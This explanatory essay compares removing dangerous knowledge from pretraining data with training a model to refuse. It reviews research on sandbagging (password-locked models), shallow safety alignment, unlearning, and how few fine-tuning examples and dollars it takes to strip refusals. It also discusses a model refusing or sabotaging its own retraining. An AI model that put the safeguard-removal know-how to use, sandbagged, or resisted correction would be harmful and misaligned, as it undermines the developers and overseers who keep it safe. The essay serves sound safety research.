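# Why absent capabilities cost more to restore than suppressed dispositions

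## Two ways a model can fail to do something

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of what a model could learn would help people do serious harm, and a developer has two broad ways to prevent that. The developer can remove a subject from the training text so that the model never learns it, or let the model learn the subject and then train it not to use what it knows. The resulting models can look the same from the outside, but the two methods differ greatly in how much further training it takes to undo them.

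Suppose someone asks two models how a laboratory made a certain virus more infectious. The first gives a vague or mistaken answer because its developer removed virology from its training text. The second replies that it cannot help because its developer trained it to decline such questions. Neither reply helps the person asking. The refusal also doesn't show whether the second model could have answered, since a developer can train a model to refuse questions it couldn't have answered anyway.

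Other kinds of training leave no such sign. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes "password-locked" models, which researchers train to solve problems properly only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. To a tester without the password, the model looks incompetent. Ordinary test scores can also mislead. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared models that had never seen certain biology texts with models that had seen them and then been trained in a way meant to scramble their handling of the subject. The two groups scored about equally badly on questions about it. With further training, the models with scrambled knowledge soon recovered it, while the models that had never seen the texts learned the subject far more slowly.

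### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict each token (about three quarters of an English word) from those before it, over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. It gains most of its factual knowledge during this stage. Midtraining is a shorter stage that uses selected or synthetic documents, before the model has had any training as a chatbot. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, train it towards answers that people prefer, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests.

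Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. Much of post-training is fine-tuning in this sense, but anyone who has the weights can do it, including someone who has downloaded an open model and wants to remove its safeguards.

The training stages use very different amounts of computing. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, 12,000 for midtraining, 2,000 for a stage on long documents and 4,000 for post-training, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. Pretraining therefore took about 93 percent of the total and post-training less than 2 percent. Measured in days, the stages of *Olmo 3* (2025) were less unequal. Pretraining lasted about 47 days, including a day and a half of midtraining, and post-training lasted about nine, partly because the team ran each of its steps several times with different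 settings.

Post-training's share of compute has also been growing. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, but developers have scaled it up since late 2024, according to *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*. When a team starts from a model someone else pretrained, reinforcement learning can take up most of the compute the team itself uses. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), one reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for continued pretraining, training on examples and training on preferences combined. So the description of post-training as "a thin layer on top" fits many models of the past few years fairly well but may be a poor fit for future ones.

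### Absent and suppressed

A *capability* is what a model knows or can do when someone brings it out fully, whether or not the model shows it by default. A *disposition* is what the model tends to do among the things it can do; much of the literature calls this a propensity. A *value* in an AI system, as used here, is a broad disposition that guides choices across many situations, such as honesty or refusing to help anyone seize power. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) uses "character" for something close to a set of values, meaning stable behavioural dispositions that shape how an agent handles ethically significant situations.

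A capability is *absent* if the model never learned it, and *suppressed* if the weights still encode it but later training keeps it from showing in the model's behaviour. The *restoration cost* is the data gathering and further training needed to bring the behaviour to the level of an unrestricted model.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, put the boundary more exactly. Their subject is unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the final weights would have been no predictably different had the true answer been the other year. In symbols, the condition is

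I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the weights after the original training, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. A model whose developer filtered out every mention of a fact before pretraining meets the condition trivially. A model trained to refuse almost certainly does not.

### The recovery curve

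Researchers can't measure that quantity directly in a real model, so they fine-tune the model and plot its performance on the missing subject against the amount of fine-tuning, with a horizontal line for the score of an unrestricted model. If the capability is suppressed, the curve should rise within a few steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights, made after a batch of examples) and level off near the line. If it is absent, the curve should climb slowly, because the model has to learn the subject from the new data. In the comparison by O'Brien and colleagues, models trained without the biology texts resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred.

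Deeb and Roger point out that relearning speed has no reliable baseline, because a model can learn some facts quickly from nothing, so a fast recovery could be ordinary learning. To rule this out, they split the unlearned facts at random, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others that couldn't be inferred from the first group. Any recovery on the second group has to come from knowledge already in the weights. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy when both were retrained the same way, under every unlearning method tested. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing alone would keep that ratio well above zero, but a figure this high leaves little doubt that most of the knowledge was still there.

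The choice of fine-tuning data can change whether an ability appears to be missing or only suppressed. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) tried to remove a memorised secret from a test model with several kinds of edit. Training on the secret itself brought it back in one to three steps, but fifty steps on background text from the same field, which never included the secret, did not bring it back at all. The paper concludes from the quick return that the edits had not removed the secret. A probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) also still detected the memorised material with a perfect score. Without the probe, the two training results would have supported opposite conclusions.

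A flat fine-tuning curve is weaker evidence that a capability is absent than a steep one is that it is suppressed. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations often restored the hidden capability, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow part of it. But in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), fine-tuning brought two password-locked versions of the open model Mistral to average accuracies of only 18 to 39 percent, while putting five worked examples in the prompt brought them to between 51 and 58 percent. The capability was present, and fine-tuning had failed to elicit it. A claim that a capability is absent therefore needs to be tested with several kinds of attack.

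### Counting the cost

Researchers report how much restoration takes in whatever unit is convenient, whether the number of examples, tokens or steps, the GPU-hours, or the price of the computing and data. These units don't convert into one another at a fixed rate, and a restoration that looks prohibitive in one unit can look trivial in another.

At the batch size that O'Brien and colleagues used, the 10,000 steps came to 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 GPU-hours. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models of the same size, 6.9 billion weights, trained with a closely similar recipe, and puts the full cost of building one from scratch at about $35,000, for about 20,000 GPU-hours at $1.75 each. At that rate the 10,000 steps cost around $60. Step counts are an especially unreliable measure because steps vary in size. A single pretraining step in that recipe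 covers over four million tokens, as many as 128 of the fine-tuning steps. The run did not bring the models up to the unrestricted level, so $60 is only the minimum cost of doing that, but the fact that they withstood 10,000 steps doesn't show that the cost would be high.

Comparing the dollar costs of two attacks means little unless the models are of similar size and both attacks have reached the same end point. The best-known figure for undoing refusals comes from *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), which reports doing it for under $200 on one GPU. That figure doesn't show that refusal is the sturdier safeguard, because the model was ten times larger, the $200 was an upper limit, and the attack worked.

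Data can cost more than computing, or it can cost nothing. The biology run used about 24,000 documents that other researchers had already collected, and its GPU-hour total doesn't include that work. An attacker can simply download the data if the missing knowledge is in public papers, but if only a few specialists have that knowledge, writing the examples could cost far more than any other expense.

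How much training it takes to restore a capability also depends on what counts as restored. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of about a billion weights on text with most medical material filtered out, then measured how much biomedical text from the PubMed archive each needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, whereas the models described earlier withstood 300 million. The experiments differ in model size and subject, but the difference in how they measure recovery probably matters most. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, well before it can answer questions about particular facts.

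The same experiment also included knowledge that fits neither definition neatly, because training pushed against it from the start. In some models, Glarou and Jaggi filtered out the medical documents and also, at regular intervals during pretraining, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting a sample of them. Supplying the knowledge to those models took the most tokens, 2.09 million, about twenty times as many as with filtering alone. Unlearning applied to the filtered model after pretraining raised the filtering-only figure to just about 150,000, so the timing of the suppression seems to matter too.

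### Why the difference matters for values

In August 1991 the organisers of a coup in Moscow ordered special forces to storm the building where the democratic opposition was sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. MacAskill and Davidson use the case to show how much one refusal can matter. Governments answer to their citizens partly because officials and soldiers sometimes refuse such orders or delay carrying them out, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that replacing these people with AI systems would remove that check. One response is to build the check into the AI systems themselves, and Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers adopt rules that stop their systems from assisting with coups.

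The developer itself is the hard case. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the document that sets out the intended values of Anthropic's model Claude, said in a talk at Yale Law School (2026) that part of the document's purpose is to "bind our hands": Claude should refuse to help even Anthropic abuse its power, but should not resist being shut down or retrained. A company that wanted an obedient model could therefore make one. On this view, the obstacle is that retraining takes time, money and staff, and some of the staff may object or tell outsiders. Carlsmith would also have companies announce any change to the intended values, but concedes that a company might not do so.

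The defence is only as strong as the value is hard to remove. If a trained-in value works like refusal training, which keeps a model from doing what it could easily do, then a developer with the weights, the data and a practised team can remove it with very little effort. MacAskill and Davidson list fine-tuning among the ways that people will get around an AI system's character. The developer may even have done the work already. Companies make "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual refusals, for testing and research; *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines one made from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Carlsmith notes that the published document does not necessarily cover such models.

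However, AI systems increasingly train other AI systems, so a model that declines to help with its own retraining might make that retraining harder. In a discussion in *1a3orn's shortform*, one participant objected that if developers retrain a model by instructing it to retrain itself, a refusal is hard to distinguish from sabotage. Another saw a clear line between openly declining a task and pretending to do it. A refusal would hold up the developer only until they found another model or a person to do the job, and it would also hinder a developer trying to correct a bad value.

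People disagree about whether a value could ever be as hard to reverse as missing knowledge is to supply. Some think it cannot, because a value only selects among things the model can already do, and a little training can change the selection. Others expect values laid down in pretraining or midtraining to hold much better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) takes this approach to its limit by starting from the first token. A third group thinks long reinforcement learning in the later stages might work a value so deeply into how the model does everything else that it would be hard to remove. Still others would rather not rely on values for this, and would leave the model without the skills it would need to carry out a wrongful order.

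## How safety training leaves knowledge in place

Many researchers think that post-training changes which of a model's abilities show in its behaviour but leaves the abilities almost unchanged. If they are right, safety training takes little compute to undo because the model has very little to relearn. The idea draws on experiments from 2023 and 2024, several of them on models small enough for researchers to examine their internal workings. Later work on larger models has supported the general idea and corrected many of the details.

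### A wrapper over an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small models on artificial tasks so that they knew exactly which skills each model had. In the main task, the model counts how often a certain letter occurs in a string. In the most informative version, pretraining almost always had the model count the letter a. Fine-tuning then trained it to count b, on strings in which b always occurred one more time than a. The model could get those strings right either by learning to count b or by continuing to count a and adding one.

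If f(x) is the old skill's output, the number of a's in the string x, then the second solution computes g(f(x)), where g adds one. Jain and colleagues call g a "wrapper". A wrapped model gives wrong answers on its original task, so the old skill seems lost to anyone who sees only the outputs.

The team used several checks to find out which solution a model had learned. The model failed on strings without the fixed difference between the letter counts, but a model that counted b's would have succeeded. The team then looked for the neurons (the model's computing units) that, when deleted, most improved its score on the old task. Deleting between 5 and 15 of them brought back the old skill and damaged the new one. Deletion can't restore a skill that fine-tuning has overwritten, so the old skill must still have been there. A probe could also read the number of a's from the activity in the model's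 layers. The team had compiled the counting program directly into the weights of a second set of models, so they could see which letters the calculation used. After gentle fine-tuning, it still used the a's.

Finally, they trained the models back towards the old task and counted the steps. When pretraining had given a model plenty of practice on both letters, the old skill came back within 100 to 1,000 steps, although the fine-tuning had lasted 10,000. In the add-one case it took about 3,000 steps, only about a third fewer than the roughly 4,500 needed by a comparison model that had learned to count b from the start and then had to learn to count a. The comparison model also needed larger adjustments at each step.

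The gap was clearer in a test on models that write very simple short stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models to stop writing plot twists and compared them with a control model whose pretraining had contained no stories with twists. Two of the fine-tuned models and the control all started with twists in 12 percent of their stories. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the two fine-tuned models had reached 44 and 56 percent, and the control 31 percent. After 300 steps, they were at 81 and 69 percent, and the control was at 44. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81 percent. Plot twists are easy to learn, so even the control did not need much training to produce them.

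Some runs changed the calculation inside the compiled models instead of producing a wrapper. This happened when the team made larger adjustments at each step and gave the model no shortcut to exploit. A model seems to learn a wrapper when a small change to an existing skill is enough to do well on the new task.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to recognise harmful requests in pretraining, and that safety training adds a route, in the last layers, from that recognition to a refusal. They studied chat models with seven and eight billion weights. They took a model that refused every harmful request in a test set, weakened its refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples, and measured whether each layer's activity favoured the words that open a refusal or the words that open a compliant answer. The signal for refusing still built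 up through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying built up earlier and went higher.

They tested this by copying activity from the safe model into the weakened one. Copying the final layer's activity restored 96.9 percent of the preference for refusing. But a model computes the first word of its reply directly from that layer's activity, so copying it was bound to restore most of the behaviour. This result is therefore weaker evidence for their account than the surviving refusal signal.

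Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found that fine-tuning can damage more than the route to refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on ten harmful examples and tracked the small set of directions in its internal activity that drive refusal. Harmful requests activated these directions less and less, and the directions also shifted. Both accounts could be right, since the other team used harmless examples. The disagreement matters most for repairing a model, because it concerns how much of the refusal machinery survives. Both teams' fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests, which they could not have done if safety training had removed what they needed to answer.

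### Toxic language that training bypassed

The counting models had no safety training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers do use for safety training. DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations of a text, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Lee and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, using pairs in which the rejected continuation was toxic.

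Much of a language model consists of neurons that each respond to one pattern and push the output in one direction. If x is the model's internal state at some point in the text, neuron i adds

σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

to that state, where kᵢ is the pattern that triggers the neuron, vᵢ is the direction in which it pushes, and σ is a function that stays near zero unless x matches kᵢ. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose vᵢ pushed towards insults and obscenities. DPO cut the model's average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, yet those neurons had hardly changed, and neither had anything else. Every block of weights had a similarity above 0.99 to its earlier self, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. What had changed was x. Many tiny adjustments in the earlier layers added up to an offset that carried the internal state away from the patterns that set off the toxic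 neurons.

To confirm this, the team made seven of those neurons easier to trigger. Toxicity went back up to 0.458 without further training, and the text stayed as fluent as before. Researchers have also undone refusals in chat models by editing the weights directly, without training.

Lee and colleagues noted that DPO had made small changes throughout the model, whereas the wrapper experiments by Jain and colleagues had found a change confined to a few neurons in the later layers. Lee and colleagues suggested that a penalty built into methods like DPO, for departing from the original model's predictions, might explain the difference. Such a penalty favours many small changes over a few big ones.

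In a follow-up study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Andrew Lee, found that the toxic neurons accounted for only a small part of the drop in toxicity. They applied DPO to four models, the largest with eight billion weights. Giving only the toxic neurons in each original model the activity they had after DPO produced between 2.5 and 24 percent of the drop, depending on the model. After DPO, slightly more than half of all the neurons they measured pushed less towards toxicity than before and the rest pushed more, and the drop was the net effect. When they transferred the activity of all the neurons that pushed less to the original models, they got more than the full drop in GPT-2 and Mistral, about 85 percent of it in Llama and about 94 percent in Gemma.

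So DPO does not work by switching off a handful of toxic neurons. The larger claim that safety training leaves knowledge in place still holds, though, because DPO again left those neurons' output directions almost unchanged in all four models. A change spread over the whole model can still be small, and a little further training should be able to reverse it.

### Refusals in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined how safety training changes a model's replies. They first tested base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers supplied the first few words of a refusal and let the model continue, the rate fell to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the wording. For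 the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4 percent to between 1 and 14 percent. Ordinary text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to comply, and the models had learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by teaching a model to begin its replies to harmful requests with a refusal.

In the chat models that Qi and colleagues studied, safety training appears to have changed mainly the first few words of a reply. The researchers took a set of harmful replies and compared the chat model's predictions at each token with the base model's. The predictions differed widely over the first few tokens and much less after that, so safety training had left the probability of the later harmful text largely unchanged. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful reply, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50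 percent.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model gets rewards or penalties only for its own replies. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to turn back from one.

Developers can improve on this. In the same paper, adding training examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal often made models more robust to several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models on safety data in stages. Compared with standard DPO, this lowered the probability of unsafe text about three times as much overall, and 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, where the effect of ordinary safety training has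 mostly faded. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still carry an internal signal of harm while they write a harmful answer, and that the signal gets clearer as the answer gets longer. It is clearest when researchers insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. A defence can use this signal to stop a reply partway through.

Safety training is therefore shallow because of the usual training recipes, and better ones can reduce the shallowness. But most of these improvements protect against people who can only choose the model's input. Someone who can retrain the model can change its predictions at every position in the reply. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that safety training may stay shallow as long as developers leave all of it to post-training, and they also insert safety judgements into the pretraining text.

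### How few examples it takes

The most widely cited measurements come from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through the company's paid service, for less than $0.20. An automated judge gave the worst possible score to 1.8 percent of the model's replies to 330 harmful requests before the fine-tuning, and to 88.8 percent afterwards. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten examples and five training steps raised the rate from 0.3 to 50 percent. Fifty examples raised it to 80 percent, and a hundred raised it no further. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make these models safe.

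The test requests did not overlap with the fine-tuning examples, so the models had lost a general disposition to refuse rather than just memorising ten bad answers. The answers they gave instead of refusing came from knowledge they already had.

In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent at the start to 22.4 percent after two steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of the reply, where safety training had also made its largest changes.

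A company that runs the fine-tuning can partly counter this by adding safety examples to the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful replies to 23 percent of requests, compared with 91.8 percent without the safety examples. This doesn't stop anyone who has the weights, including the developer, because they can leave the safety examples out.

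These models are all old and much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Work on newer open models has mostly stayed at a similar scale. *TamperBench* (2026) runs the same set of attacks against 21 open models of up to eight billion weights, with some tests on models of 32 and 70 billion. It measures general ability as well as refusals, because an attack that stops refusals but ruins the model restores little.

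### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals unintentionally. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that this happened when they fine-tuned models on popular datasets of ordinary questions and answers. One pass through one such dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 5.5 to 31.8 percent, and Llama-2-7B-Chat's from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. A second dataset had a somewhat weaker effect on both models. Under the wrapper account, which Jain and colleagues published soon afterwards, this happens because later training that uses a skill easily dislodges the wrapper on top of it.

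Guo and colleagues got larger losses from much less data. Extra safety training had brought one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to zero harmful replies, but training it on 100 harmless examples raised the rate to 85.7 percent. Some earlier researchers had blamed such losses on a few examples that happen to conflict with the safety training, so Guo and colleagues selected the 100 examples that conflicted with it least. The losses were mostly smaller, but every model they tested this way still gave harmful replies to more than half of the requests.

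They also measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, on which guessing scores 25 percent. The table gives their results for the standard chat versions of the two models, before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

| Further training | Llama: harmful replies | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: harmful replies | Qwen: MMLU |
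|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild compared with the loss of safety, which is fair for Qwen after 100 examples. But Llama lost almost 14 points, and after 5,000 examples it was close to guessing. In those runs fine-tuning damaged the model as a whole, and the refusals may have been lost as part of that damage. The LoRA run on Llama with 5,000 examples is better evidence that safety can be lost separately, because the model kept nearly all its general knowledge and still began to answer almost half of the harmful requests. Qwen hardly changed under the same fine-tuning,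 so accidental loss of safety depends on both the model and the fine-tuning method.

Refusals also returned quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful replies back to zero. After 5,000 harmless examples, it took fifty. Starting the reply with a few words of apology also helped restore refusals, without any further training. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model's ability to recognize harm had survived. That is probably true, but the effect of the apology is weak evidence that anything from *safety training* survived, because it also works on base models, which have had no safety training. The ten-example result would be more informative if compared with the number of examples a model without safety training needs, since refusing in a set form of words is easy to learn from scratch.

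In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained one model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal and another to answer them with a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. Both models learned their sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps. The finished chat models they examined also relied on stock phrases. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with the same few words. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a refusal has little connection to the rest of what the model knows about language or the request, and that this is why later training overwrites it so easily.

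One proposed remedy is to train on answers that explain what is wrong with each particular request, in language the model would be likely to produce anyway. Three models trained this way gave harmful replies to between 11 and 35 percent of test requests. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, they did so for between 59 and 70 percent, compared with 75 to 87 percent for models trained on fixed refusals. The way developers teach a safe behaviour therefore affects how long it lasts. But in these experiments, even models trained with the better method gave harmful replies to most of the test requests after fine-tuning that was not designed to make them unsafe.

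### Unlearning, and why a low score is not enough

Developers who find refusals too fragile can try to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. Unlearning aims to do this after pretraining, without the expense of filtering the data and starting again. One common method trains the model to minimise

L = −L_forget + α L_retain

where L_forget is the model's prediction error on the text it is supposed to forget, L_retain is its error on other text, and α sets how much the second matters. The minus sign makes training push the error on the unwanted text up. Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disturbs the model's internal activity in certain layers whenever it reads text on the dangerous subject. A third trains the model on wrong answers.

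None of these methods measures whether the facts are still in the weights. In the formula above, for instance, L falls when the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text for any reason. Training could cause this by erasing the facts, or by leaving them in place and interfering with the steps that turn them into an answer. Either way, the model gives wrong answers on the forgotten subject and right ones elsewhere, so an exam can't show which happened. The wrapper experiments suggest that training tends to interfere rather than erase when interfering takes a smaller change to the weights, and the pressure to keep everything else intact favours small changes.

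Deeb and Roger's retraining test, described earlier, works because interference tends to affect many facts in the same way. If unlearning has blocked a set of facts like this, retraining on some of them should unblock the rest. Most of the facts left out of retraining did come back, so unlearning had mainly hidden them.

Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth dates and checked that learning some of the dates didn't help a model guess others. When a model with no earlier training on the dates learned some of them, its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2 percent, not far above guessing. In the second, they taught a model the invented dates by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of the dates. Accuracy on the suppressed dates fell to 35 percent, but retraining on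 some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83 percent. The test therefore works in a case where the facts are known to be present.

Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU, an unlearning method, until the model scored only 25 percent on questions it was supposed to keep answering, but retraining still recovered much of what it was supposed to have forgotten. A technique designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult also failed to keep the knowledge hidden. Examining a model's internals is not a reliable way to check whether knowledge remains. Deeb and Roger note that probes fail to find the missing knowledge in models treated with RMU, even though other researchers have extracted it from such models with carefully written prompts.

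The one exception was the invented birth dates, which the model had learned from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. After two of the three unlearning methods, retraining brought accuracy back to less than 35 percent of the original model's. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, so later training can remove them. They tested this on only one dataset. If it holds more widely, it is discouraging for values that developers add late in training, because later training might erase those values, whereas it only hides knowledge learned in pretraining.

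The test cannot prove that facts are gone, because retraining might fail to recover facts that unlearning had hidden one at a time, each in a different part of the model. It also needs facts that are independent of one another, and nobody can divide a skill such as programming into pieces of that kind. Deeb and Roger tested only methods that were current in 2024.

A model that scores no better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology may still need only a few hundred training examples to start using what it has learned. Records of its training data are better evidence that the knowledge is absent than the score is.

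## Experiments on models that never learned a subject

The most reliable way to be sure that a model never learned a subject is to control its training data from the start. Several teams have pretrained models on nearly the same text, leaving one subject out for some of them, and then measured how much training on that subject closes the gap. Each comparison needs its own pretraining run, so most of the models are small. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, used comparatively large models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

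### Removing the text

The subject was biology that might be relevant to biological weapons, with published papers and exam questions used in place of truly dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 papers collected for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public exam on such knowledge. A language model extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from about 15,000 of the papers. The team kept only the 6,178 terms for which sensitive papers accounted for at least 40 percent of occurrences in a larger set of biology papers.

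Any document with two or more of these terms counted as suspect. The strong filter deleted every suspect document, 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the midtraining documents. The weak filter did the same to the pretraining documents, but it deleted a suspect midtraining document only if a small classifier also flagged it, which removed 4.96 percent of the midtraining documents. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

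The list of terms was deliberately crude. It caught 98 percent of the sensitive documents in a labelled test set, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even the most elaborate version of the filter increased training compute by less than 1 percent.

### Keeping guesswork out of the scores

A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the subject. The WMDP biology questions offer four answers each, and always choosing the longest one scores 46 percent. Three other language models scored between 50 and 55 percent when they saw only the answers. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly this way, which left 868.

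They also used a version of the exam that doesn't show the model the options. For each question, they calculated the probability the model gave each of the four answers as a continuation of the text, corrected for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. This worked for 1,076 questions. Guessing scores 25 percent on either version.

| Model | Options shown | Options hidden | Average of four general tests |
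|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did better with the options shown, perhaps because knowledge of general biology or leftover clues in the answers helped. The filter might also have removed practice with exam questions. To test this, the team trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both improved by about two points, and the gap between them remained.

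The gap was only 8 to 12 points. The team stopped pretraining once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the full exam, so even that model knew the subject only moderately well. An attacker therefore had a low target, which makes the filtered models' resistance more impressive. But the experiment can't show how much training a filtered model would need to gain real expertise.

### Ten thousand steps of training on the missing subject

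O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on two passes through the WMDP papers, which took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two of the four runs adjusted all the weights and two used LoRA. The team also tried mixing in ordinary text, which didn't help. None of the ten earlier studies they list had run such an attack for more than 3,000 steps.

The comparison model was the unfiltered model with an added safeguard called circuit breaking. This safeguard trains a model to shift its internal activity on sensitive text to a direction unrelated to the original, while keeping its activity on other text the same. Before any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the exam with answer options and slightly worse on the exam without them. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning on the biology papers as models with safeguards of this kind.

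The two safeguards differed even more clearly after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, which quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. The text couldn't have taught the models the missing biology, so the biology the circuit-broken model recovered must already have been in its weights. This comparison avoids the problem, raised by Deeb and Roger, of distinguishing recovered knowledge from new learning.

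One attack did raise the filtered models' scores, but only when the exam questions included answer options. O'Brien and colleagues searched for small changes to the model's internal activity, rather than its weights, that made it answer 32 sample questions correctly. They then applied the same changes while the model answered other questions. They suspect that the changes exploited a trick for multiple-choice questions.

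They also tried to strengthen the filter by having another model rewrite the sensitive papers with false biology and mixing the results into the midtraining text. This slowed relearning slightly on one version of the exam but had no other benefit. It often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because even false papers made the models familiar with the vocabulary.

### What the attack cost

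The 305 million tokens are about 0.06 percent of the 550 billion used to train each model. Training one model took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs. The fine-tuning took 34 GPU-hours, or 0.2 percent as many.

Even the 34 GPU-hours probably overstates the compute needed for one attack. O'Brien and colleagues don't make clear whether that figure covers one run or all four. At the speed of the original training, 305 million tokens would take just under 9 GPU-hours and four such runs about 35, so the figure most likely covers all four. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) read it that way too in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They estimate that one run that adjusts all the weights takes about 10 GPU-hours, or $50.

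Maiwald and colleagues conclude that an attacker with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. That conclusion goes beyond the original result, because the attack stopped before the models had recovered. But an attacker who needed ten times as much training would still pay only about $500, so filtering was expensive to undo only compared with safeguards that cost almost nothing to remove.

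O'Brien and colleagues similarly point out that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps has the equipment and skill to continue for thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be the real bottleneck. The WMDP paper reports spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues infer that a suitable training set could require tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert time. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. They add that nobody knows how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how well it works.

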